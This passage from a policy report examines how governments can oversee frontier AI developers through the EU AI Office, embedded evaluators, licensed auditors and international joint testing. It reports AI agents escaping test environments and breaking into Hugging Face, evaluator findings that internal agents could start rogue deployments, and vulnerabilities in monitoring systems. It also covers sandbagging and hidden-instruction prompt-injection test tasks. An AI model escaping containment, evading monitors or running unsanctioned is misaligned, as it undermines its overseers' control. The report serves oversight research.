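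On any of these figures, the team is less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate its staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, as a team of 40 could give very little attention to each of dozens of developers.

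The office can also buy expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including ways to evaluate models for risks involving weapons, hacking and loss of control. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Contractors help with a shortage of staff, but the office still needs people who can judge the quality of their work.

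#### The scientific panel

The Act provides for a panel of independent experts, who can send the office a "qualified alert" when they believe a model poses a systemic risk. The office can then evaluate the model on the basis of that alert. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the 60 members, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

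The list includes many people whom the office could hardly afford to employ full-time. Four members, Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, chaired or co-chaired groups that drafted the code. They know what the drafters meant by each commitment, but they may be slow to conclude that one was a mistake. Some members have past or present ties to the industry. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for instance, used to work at OpenAI. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, so companies and critics can at least check these ties.

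Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the scientific panel's alerts during the year before it gained its full powers. The Commission didn't appoint the panel's members until June 2026, when that year was nearly over.

#### Access to the strongest models

The Next Web reports that the EU had tried for months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June 2026. The British institute had already published its results on Mythos Preview in April. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered the access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's work in this field.

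The delay came before the Commission could compel access, so it shows how little leverage a power gives before it takes effect. Virkkunen told Parliament that access would become mandatory from August where necessary. There appears to be no public record that the AI Office has used that power since then, or that it has done its own evaluation of a leading 2026 model. A European order would also work badly if Washington again restricted exports of a model, because the developer might be unable to obey both governments.

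### The first months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found the office very cooperative before August and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready.

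The harder cases began with that summer's hacking incidents. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Anthropic also disclosed similar break-ins by its own models.

A Commission spokesman responded on 11 September by telling the companies to get their house in order and reminding them that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

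OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents. The office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The scientific panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the office asked the two companies about every time a model had escaped containment, whether any of these escapes had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

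By early December the Commission had announced no fine, recall or finding of a breach under these rules. Four months is too short to call that a failure, but there are two reasons to doubt that penalties will come soon.

One is legal, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission may be able to argue otherwise in OpenAI's case. Stan reports that one of the two models involved was the company's flagship, Sol, which went on sale in July, and the code expects developers to manage a model's risks throughout its life. That argument is much weaker for a model that no customer has ever used, which leaves a serious gap.

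The other is political. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commission's leaders hadn't decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. A developer deciding how carefully to answer the AI Office will consider the politics as well as the text of the Act.

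### Can a fine replace expertise?

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could save €200 million (*S*) by rushing its safety tests to release a model sooner. The largest possible fine (*X*) is 3% of turnover, or €1.5 billion. If *q* is the chance that the office recognises the breach, proves it and imposes the fine, rushing is a bad bet for the company when

*q* × *X* > *S*.

The fine deters rushing only if *q*, the chance that the office catches a rushed test, is above about 13%. If the office catches one rushed test in twenty, the expected fine is €75 million and the company still gains by rushing. If it catches one in three, the expected fine is €500 million and the company loses. The money at stake is the same in both cases, so the difference comes mostly from the skill of the office's staff. Legal power and expertise multiply each other's effect, so a very large fine adds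 little if nobody can recognise a bad test.

Raising the fine can make up for some lack of skill, but only if companies believe they would have to pay it. If this developer expected the Commission to settle for a tenth of the maximum, even certain detection wouldn't deter it, because a €150 million fine is less than it saves.

The calculation looks much better for the office when a breach is easy to see, such as a missed deadline or a question left blank. Many of the code's duties are of this kind. For example, one commitment requires signatories to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for this commitment, which an official could use without having tested a model. The danger is that the office will enforce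 what it can check easily and companies will put their effort into paperwork.

Fines can also improve the evidence, since the Act penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The office used this power well when it asked for every escape, including those the companies hadn't publicised. Anthropic's first search of its own records missed one of its incidents, and a company that risks a fine for an incomplete answer has a reason to search again. But the office needed expertise to think of asking for all the incidents and to recognise that the earlier documents were inadequate. In this case it seems to have had enough. Deciding whether the companies' new containment measures would hold is harder, and there is no public evidence yet of how well the office can do that.

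The office has also set up a confidential channel for company insiders to report violations. An engineer who tells the office which test the company skipped could save its staff months of reading, and would raise *q* with very little effort.

### Between orchestration and co-optation

Of the four modes of indirect governance, the EU's arrangement is closest to co-optation, because companies that break the Act can face orders and sanctions. The code still has some features of orchestration, because companies sign it voluntarily and the office would rather talk with them than issue orders.

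The EU's approach differs from pure orchestration mainly in what happens when cooperation fails. If every signatory left the code, the AI Act's duties and fines would still apply, and the Commission could write binding common rules. The EU therefore has a better legal fallback than the sponsors of the Seoul commitments or the American accord. Its technical fallback is weaker, because the AI Office's team of about 40 would then have to assess each company's methods without a shared standard.

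The theory also predicts that companies will be less candid with someone who can punish them. Anthropic's dealings with two public bodies in 2026 hint at this. It agreed to share the full records of the July incident with the British institute, which can't fine it, but the AI Office considered the first documents it received from the company inadequate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the institute had run the July test itself and the two bodies were asking about different incidents. But any company's lawyers will be more careful about volunteering a document that could become evidence against it.

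A government could try to keep companies candid while still controlling them by placing its testers outside the body that imposes fines. It would then have to decide what the testers must tell that body. Companies will treat the testers as part of the regulator if they report everything, but the regulator will need its own experts if it receives nothing from them.

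## Using independent evaluators and licensed auditors

An official can also consult experts who work for neither the government nor the developer. Even an official who can't run a test may learn something by comparing two accounts of it. If a company reports that a risk is low and an outside evaluator disagrees, the official knows where to start asking questions.

Agreement between the developer and the evaluator is less informative, because both may have made the same mistake. The evaluator is also another intermediary, and a government that can't judge the developer's work may be unable to judge the evaluator's either.

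In autumn 2026 Anthropic let staff from the nonprofit METR work inside the company, and OpenAI made narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Other people have proposed using publicly funded research centres, or private regulators licensed by the government. These arrangements differ in who has power over the evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Access | Who can block publication |
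|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR took no fee for its autumn assessment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens | Anthropic | "Employee-like" | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | OpenAI | Agreed separately for each project | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
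| Public research centres (proposed) | Federal government | Defense Department | Whatever developers provide voluntarily | Federal agencies, for classified findings |
| Licensed private regulators (proposed) | Companies | Each company, from a licensed list | Whatever the regulator requires | Depends on the licensing rules |

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and sees some of the information its staff see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before then, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors it. Pre-release tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

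Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for every frontier developer to give evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic started in October with six METR employees, who received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

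OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced four narrower projects:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.
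- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Outsiders know least about the models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will be able to study at least one of these, but it can't publish what it finds.

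Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can do with information from employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which bar Apollo from publishing something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

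Mowshowitz welcomes the projects because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he concludes that the projects don't fulfill Altman's promise. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and likens its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Officials should probably count Goodfire as extra help for OpenAI rather than a check on it.

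The government isn't a party to any of these agreements. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an official would see only the redacted version. A government that relies on such work should ask for the full report, and one with the EU's power to demand documents could probably insist on it.

### What the evaluators have found

METR has done most of the completed work, some of it before the companies announced that they were embedding evaluators. The OpenAI projects had barely started by early December and appear to have produced no reports yet.

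The broadest assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it monitored them. METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. METR expected the risk to get substantially worse within months.

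A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and, according to METR, discovered several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a similar exercise by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, which also found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

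In some of its reviews, METR disagrees with the company it is reviewing. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR then updated its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

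This second review also shows what private access adds. Anthropic stated in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public wording wasn't false, but "roughly two" would have been more informative to an official.

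The estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before came from METR's separate assessment, published the same day. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that Bot Mutiny gives as 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

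An outsider can't easily check that 80%, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, since rivals would benefit from a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up research. But the redactions make the public version closer to an expert's verdict than to an audit a reader can follow.

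Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That figure would have been very useful to a government trying to compare its own effort with a developer's.

### How independent the evaluators are

METR openly acknowledges that its need for access affects its work. In its report on the four companies, it says it let any company withdraw silently, challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and each decision can be justified. But a government deciding where to send inspectors would want to know which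 company was doing worst.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Ties this close might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

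Rules on conflicts of interest would help only up to a point. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter published by the AI Evaluator Forum, asks that evaluators not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings. The forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

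This worry is plausible. During the autumn assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have the conflict. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The evaluators' donors may have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), traces much of the field's growth to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing existential risks. Such donors might prefer alarming findings, while an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be mild. These pressures don't reliably cancel out. METR's published findings include both reassurance and criticism, so they don't suggest a simple bias in either direction,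 but outsiders can't see the claims METR left out.

A more basic problem is that evaluators don't yet agree on methods for answering some of the most important questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against talk of "auditing" when nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An AI evaluator can check whether a company ran a promised test or whether its monitoring covers every internal agent, much as a financial auditor compares a company's books with accounting rules. But deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable takes judgement, and the official should ask to see the evidence behind that judgement.

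### Publicly funded research centres

The United States already has institutions that have expertise in computer security and don't depend on AI companies for money. They include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The government funds them through long-term contracts that restrict their outside work.

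The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using these centres to strengthen the testing process in Executive Order 14409. At present, the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, and no outside body is responsible for identifying flaws in the threshold. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose qualified centres to act as third-party assessors, and federal agencies would keep the final decision.

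The proposal largely solves the problem of company money. The centres also have secure facilities and existing contracts, which should make them quicker to set up than a new institute. But people experienced in testing ordinary software for security flaws may not be able to get the best performance out of a new AI model, so the government would need to check that first. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days the order allows for testing.

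The centres would depend on the government instead. An administration that could stop CAISI from publishing could probably do the same to a centre whose contract it controls. Developers would still decide whether to take part. The centres would therefore be better at catching the government's mistakes than at getting information from a reluctant company, and they would catch those mistakes mostly in secret.

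### Private regulators with a licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose a more ambitious arrangement in *Regulatory Markets*. They think governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while industry standards leave choices about public values to people whom nobody elected. Their solution is to let the government choose the goals and make private firms compete to achieve them:

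1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This could be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but each company can choose which one.
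4. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations. It might also build its own technology, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI handled them.
5. The government audits the regulators against the outcomes and makes rules that keep them honest and in competition.

A licensed regulator can pay specialists private-sector salaries, and it has a commercial reason to invent cheaper inspection methods. It could also work in many countries at once, so a small country that could never build its own testing institute might license a regulator that already inspects the same developers elsewhere.

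The government no longer needs to know how to test a model, but it still needs to know whether a regulator's tests work. For harms like fraud or car accidents, it can count cases. If accidents are twice as common among one regulator's clients, something is probably wrong. With AI-assisted biological weapons, there may be no attacks for years, whether a regulator is strict or careless. The government would have to judge regulators by their test methods instead, which requires the expertise it was trying to do without. The mechanism therefore seems better suited to frequent, measurable harms than to catastrophes. Hadfield and Clark accept that it won't work in all circumstances.

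#### Protection from lawsuits instead of compulsion

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over customers' misuse of their models. Ball favours certifying companies rather than models because developers now change their models so often that a rule about one version quickly goes out of date.

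California considered a bill along these lines, SB 813, under which the attorney general would license the certifying bodies. Anton Leicht criticised it in a 2025 Dispatch article, *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, after a legislative committee had put it on hold. He points out that companies will seek certification only if they fear liability, so legislators who want the scheme to succeed have a reason to leave liability law unclear. He also doubts that lawsuits frighten developers who believe they are about to transform the world. He expects that officials would gradually lose touch with the technology because others were handling it, as the theory of the governor's dilemma predicts.

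If a scheme gives certified developers legal protection and a certifier approves a careless one, someone harmed by a customer's misuse of the model may be unable to sue. Hadfield and Freedman explain in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that a more cautious bill introduced in Ohio would give a verified developer only a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, so a victim could still win by proving that the company had been careless. They would also let the government revoke a verifier's licence if it had lost its independence or its methods had become obsolete. Revocation is a strong sanction, but officials would first have to notice the problem.

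### The precedent of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began to charge the borrowers, and in 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began designating the agencies whose ratings counted under its financial rules. A borrower often needed a rating from one of a few approved agencies and could choose which to pay. This arrangement is close to the one Hadfield and Clark propose, although the SEC had very little control over the agencies until Congress gave it more in 2006.

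Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into complicated securities and needed high ratings to sell them. A bank could show a security to several rating agencies and hire the one that gave the most favourable view. The official inquiry into the crisis found that agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006. Overoptimistic models of house prices were also to blame, so the agencies' desire to please clients doesn't explain every bad rating.

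More competition among rating agencies didn't fix this. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied corporate bond ratings during the period when a third agency, Fitch, was taking business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. They found that the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Competition improves a service when customers want a good one, but a company that has to buy oversight may prefer a regulator that asks few questions.

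Shopping around can work even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in a model, and the mistakes are independent. If a company can consult *n* of them in private and publish only the best result, the chance that it gets approval is

1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the law instead requires all *n* to approve the model, the chance is 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>.

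| Evaluators | Company publishes the best result | All must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

The same three evaluators can therefore make a flawed model much more or much less likely to pass. Real evaluators share methods, funders and former colleagues, so their mistakes won't be independent and the last column is too optimistic. Requiring unanimous approval would also hold back some safe models. A reasonable compromise is to make companies register every evaluation before it starts, publish all the results, and explain any cancellations. An official can enforce this rule without understanding the tests, and the rule would have exposed a company that left METR's four-company exercise.

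After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to some securities, so that banks couldn't choose their own. The final law, passed in 2010, left the decision to the SEC, which studied the idea but never adopted it. Borrowers still generally choose and pay the agencies that rate them. A government setting up a system of AI evaluators from scratch has an easier task, because it could charge all frontier developers a levy and assign the evaluators itself before anyone has built a business on being chosen and paid by developers.

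A government that licensed evaluators would need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Investors could check credit rating agencies' predictions against decades of defaults, but AI evaluators have no such record for catastrophes. State testers could partly make up for this by training a hidden flaw into an open-weight model, giving a copy to every licensed evaluator and seeing who found the flaw. Evaluators might try harder if they realised they were being tested, so the testers should also repeat a few ordinary evaluations without warning. A ministry would need testers on staff to do this, though a team of ten might be enough to supervise a dozen evaluators.

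## Sharing expertise between governments

Even ten testers may be more than a small country can afford. Most governments host no frontier developer, and very few could spend close to the British institute's £66 million a year. Governments can avoid duplicate spending by sharing tests, because designing a good test takes a lot of skilled work but running it again is cheap. Running the British institute's 71 hacking tasks costs a few thousand dollars per model. If ten governments each put £2 million a year into a common pool, they would have more than twice the budget of the American centre.

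But a government can make only limited use of a shared test if it has no model to run it on. In 2026, some governments got the most capable models months after others did.

### The international network

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI.

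In December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

All ten members are still in the group. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guide's advice on how to choose a test, get the best performance from a model, keep records and make results comparable. The guide is mainly for independent evaluators, but a new government team could use it too. The members plan to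 work on guidance for testing agents next.

### What joint tests taught the testers

Members have run three joint tests. The first was a small pilot in 2024, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest dealt with AI agents, and the members published its results in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), which doesn't list the United States among the participants.

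Singapore led the half of the exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of private information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu, using simulated tools for actions such as reading files. Some tasks openly asked for help with a crime. Others were harmless in themselves, but a file the model had to read contained a hidden instruction to send data to a stranger. People who knew each language and two other models judged whether the model had acted safely in each run.

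| | Average | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (larger, closed) acted safely | 46% | 33–57% |
| Model B (smaller, open-weight) acted safely | 23% | 14–35% |
| Judge model C disagreed with people | 23% | 15–36% |
| Judge model D disagreed with people | 28% | 23–41% |

A low score doesn't always mean dangerous behaviour, because on some tasks a model also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't use the tools.

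Small differences between languages mean little, because each model attempted each task only once. For a score of 46% on 156 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08,

or about eight percentage points either way. Different people also judged different languages. If French speakers were stricter than Korean speakers, the model would look less safe in French even if it behaved identically.

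Seah and colleagues describe disagreements among the people judging the runs. Sometimes one person saw harm and another didn't, and the purpose of some tasks was unclear. One question was whether it is safe to send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing their name. Some people marked every run as a pass or a fail, while others often marked runs as impossible to judge. Governments that want comparable results therefore have to agree on what counts as a failure for each unclear task before they start.

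The judge models couldn't resolve these disagreements. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and the judge models classified the request as harmless. They usually graded more leniently than people did, and they disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that borrows an automated grader developed in English should first compare its grades with those of people who speak the country's own languages.

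Britain led the other half of the exercise, which covered hacking. Its institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on two public sets of tasks and varied one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made little difference, but changing the task set made a very large difference. Two governments that used different sets could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same model.

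Chance also affected the results. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others, so two careful testers who each tried those tasks once could easily have reported different results. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts per task seems a reasonable starting point for a team with little money.

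Some lessons went out of date quickly. Neither model gained much from more than a million tokens, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. A year later, UK AISI found newer models that solved some hacking tasks only after 10 million tokens. Its summary of the project, *International joint testing exercise*, had warned that this could happen with more capable models. A government that borrows test settings should therefore check how old they are.

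The summary also mistakenly reports that Model F did worse when testers made its answers more random, while the full report attributes this to Model E. The mistake is minor, but an official who relies on another government's summary could not notice it.

### Software, bilateral agreements and a common report

Members already share a lot of software. Singapore ran its half of the third exercise on its own test program, Moonshot. The hacking half used two British tools, Inspect and the statistics package HiBayES, along with code that the American centre had published for one of the task sets. Published code is one of the safest things to borrow because it remains available if its author withdraws from a project.

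Two governments can share more with each other than ten can. In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed that their institutes would develop tests together, run at least one joint test and explore exchanging staff. The institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release. Britain made a similar agreement with Canada in May 2024 that included temporary staff exchanges. Such exchanges are especially useful to a small country, because someone who spends six months on a British testing team brings back practical skills that a guide cannot fully convey.

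An official with no technical staff can start with the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the British institute hosts its secretariat, but independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio decide its content. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The report doesn't recommend particular policies, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to use the same evidence.

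The report can help an official question a company. If a developer presents a low score as proof that its model is harmless, the official can read about poor elicitation and sandbagging in the report, then ask how the company ruled them out. But the report surveys published evidence and doesn't test new models. The 2026 edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a finance ministry couldn't have used it to find out whether that model threatened the country's banks.

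### Unequal access to Mythos

Companies decide country by country who may test a closed model. The European Union's experience with Anthropic's Mythos models is the best-documented case from 2026. The British institute published its results on Mythos Preview in April. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also wanted access because the model had found flaws in systems that European banks use, but no European institution could see those findings, according to The Next Web.

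On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get access to Mythos. Eleven days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order cut ENISA off, while some organisations that already had the older preview, including Cisco and Dragos, kept it.

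ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September. This table compares its access with Britain's:

| Model | Release | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Published results that month | No access in April |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Was running it by July | September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | After release | Not when it received Mythos 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Before release | About a week after release |

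The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The article adds that nobody has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so the agency may have a version with its safeguards on.

The EU's powers to demand access took effect in August, shortly before ENISA got both models. These powers may have helped, but the European Commission hasn't said so, and OpenAI may just have been more willing than Anthropic to give access. ENISA also serves 27 countries with a combined market that no frontier developer would want to lose. A small country on its own would have much less bargaining power.

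Britain's better position wasn't secure either. The British institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). British users still lost the model in June, under an American order that didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Before launching Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic gave the model to American organisations but not to their British counterparts, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

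Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a senior US official who said the policy had been for the US to review every new frontier model first. If so, British testers may have been getting access after the Americans for some time without the public knowing.

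Britain got its access back in October. According to Stan, AI minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied for this and was "very confident" that it would continue. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Secrecy and diverging aims

Even when a friendly government has tested a model, it may be unable to share what it learned. Because of the secrecy around American testing, foreign officials can learn what the American centre has found since June 2026 only if Washington tells them.

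Some secrecy about tests is sensible. In a paper for the network, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous material, such as biological test questions and methods for bypassing safeguards. A foreign government would often need that material to repeat the test. Countries with long-standing intelligence agreements, such as Australia and Canada, can probably get some of it from the American or British government, while Kenya presumably gets less.

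The members also want different things from the network. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. That is normal for a national body, but it means the centre is unlikely to put other members' needs first. These differing aims also make ambitious agreements less likely. The network's first guide covers how to measure a model, which members can agree on fairly easily. Agreeing on how much risk is too much would be far harder, because such an agreement might force a company to delay a product.

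The new name may therefore reflect a reasonable compromise. A network that sticks to measurement can keep the United States as a member, and small countries need good measurements whatever they decide to do with them. The drawback is that no member has promised to warn the others about a dangerous model.

A country that relies on Britain for its testing depends on British officials to share their results, and on the American companies and government that decide what Britain can test. If, for example, British testers got nine in ten models before release and passed on a useful warning in time for half of those, their partner would get timely warnings about only 45% of releases. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by The Next Web, called any British AI strategy that relied on Britain's testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious". That may be too pessimistic, since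 access resumed within weeks, but a country that uses Britain's results should plan for another interruption.

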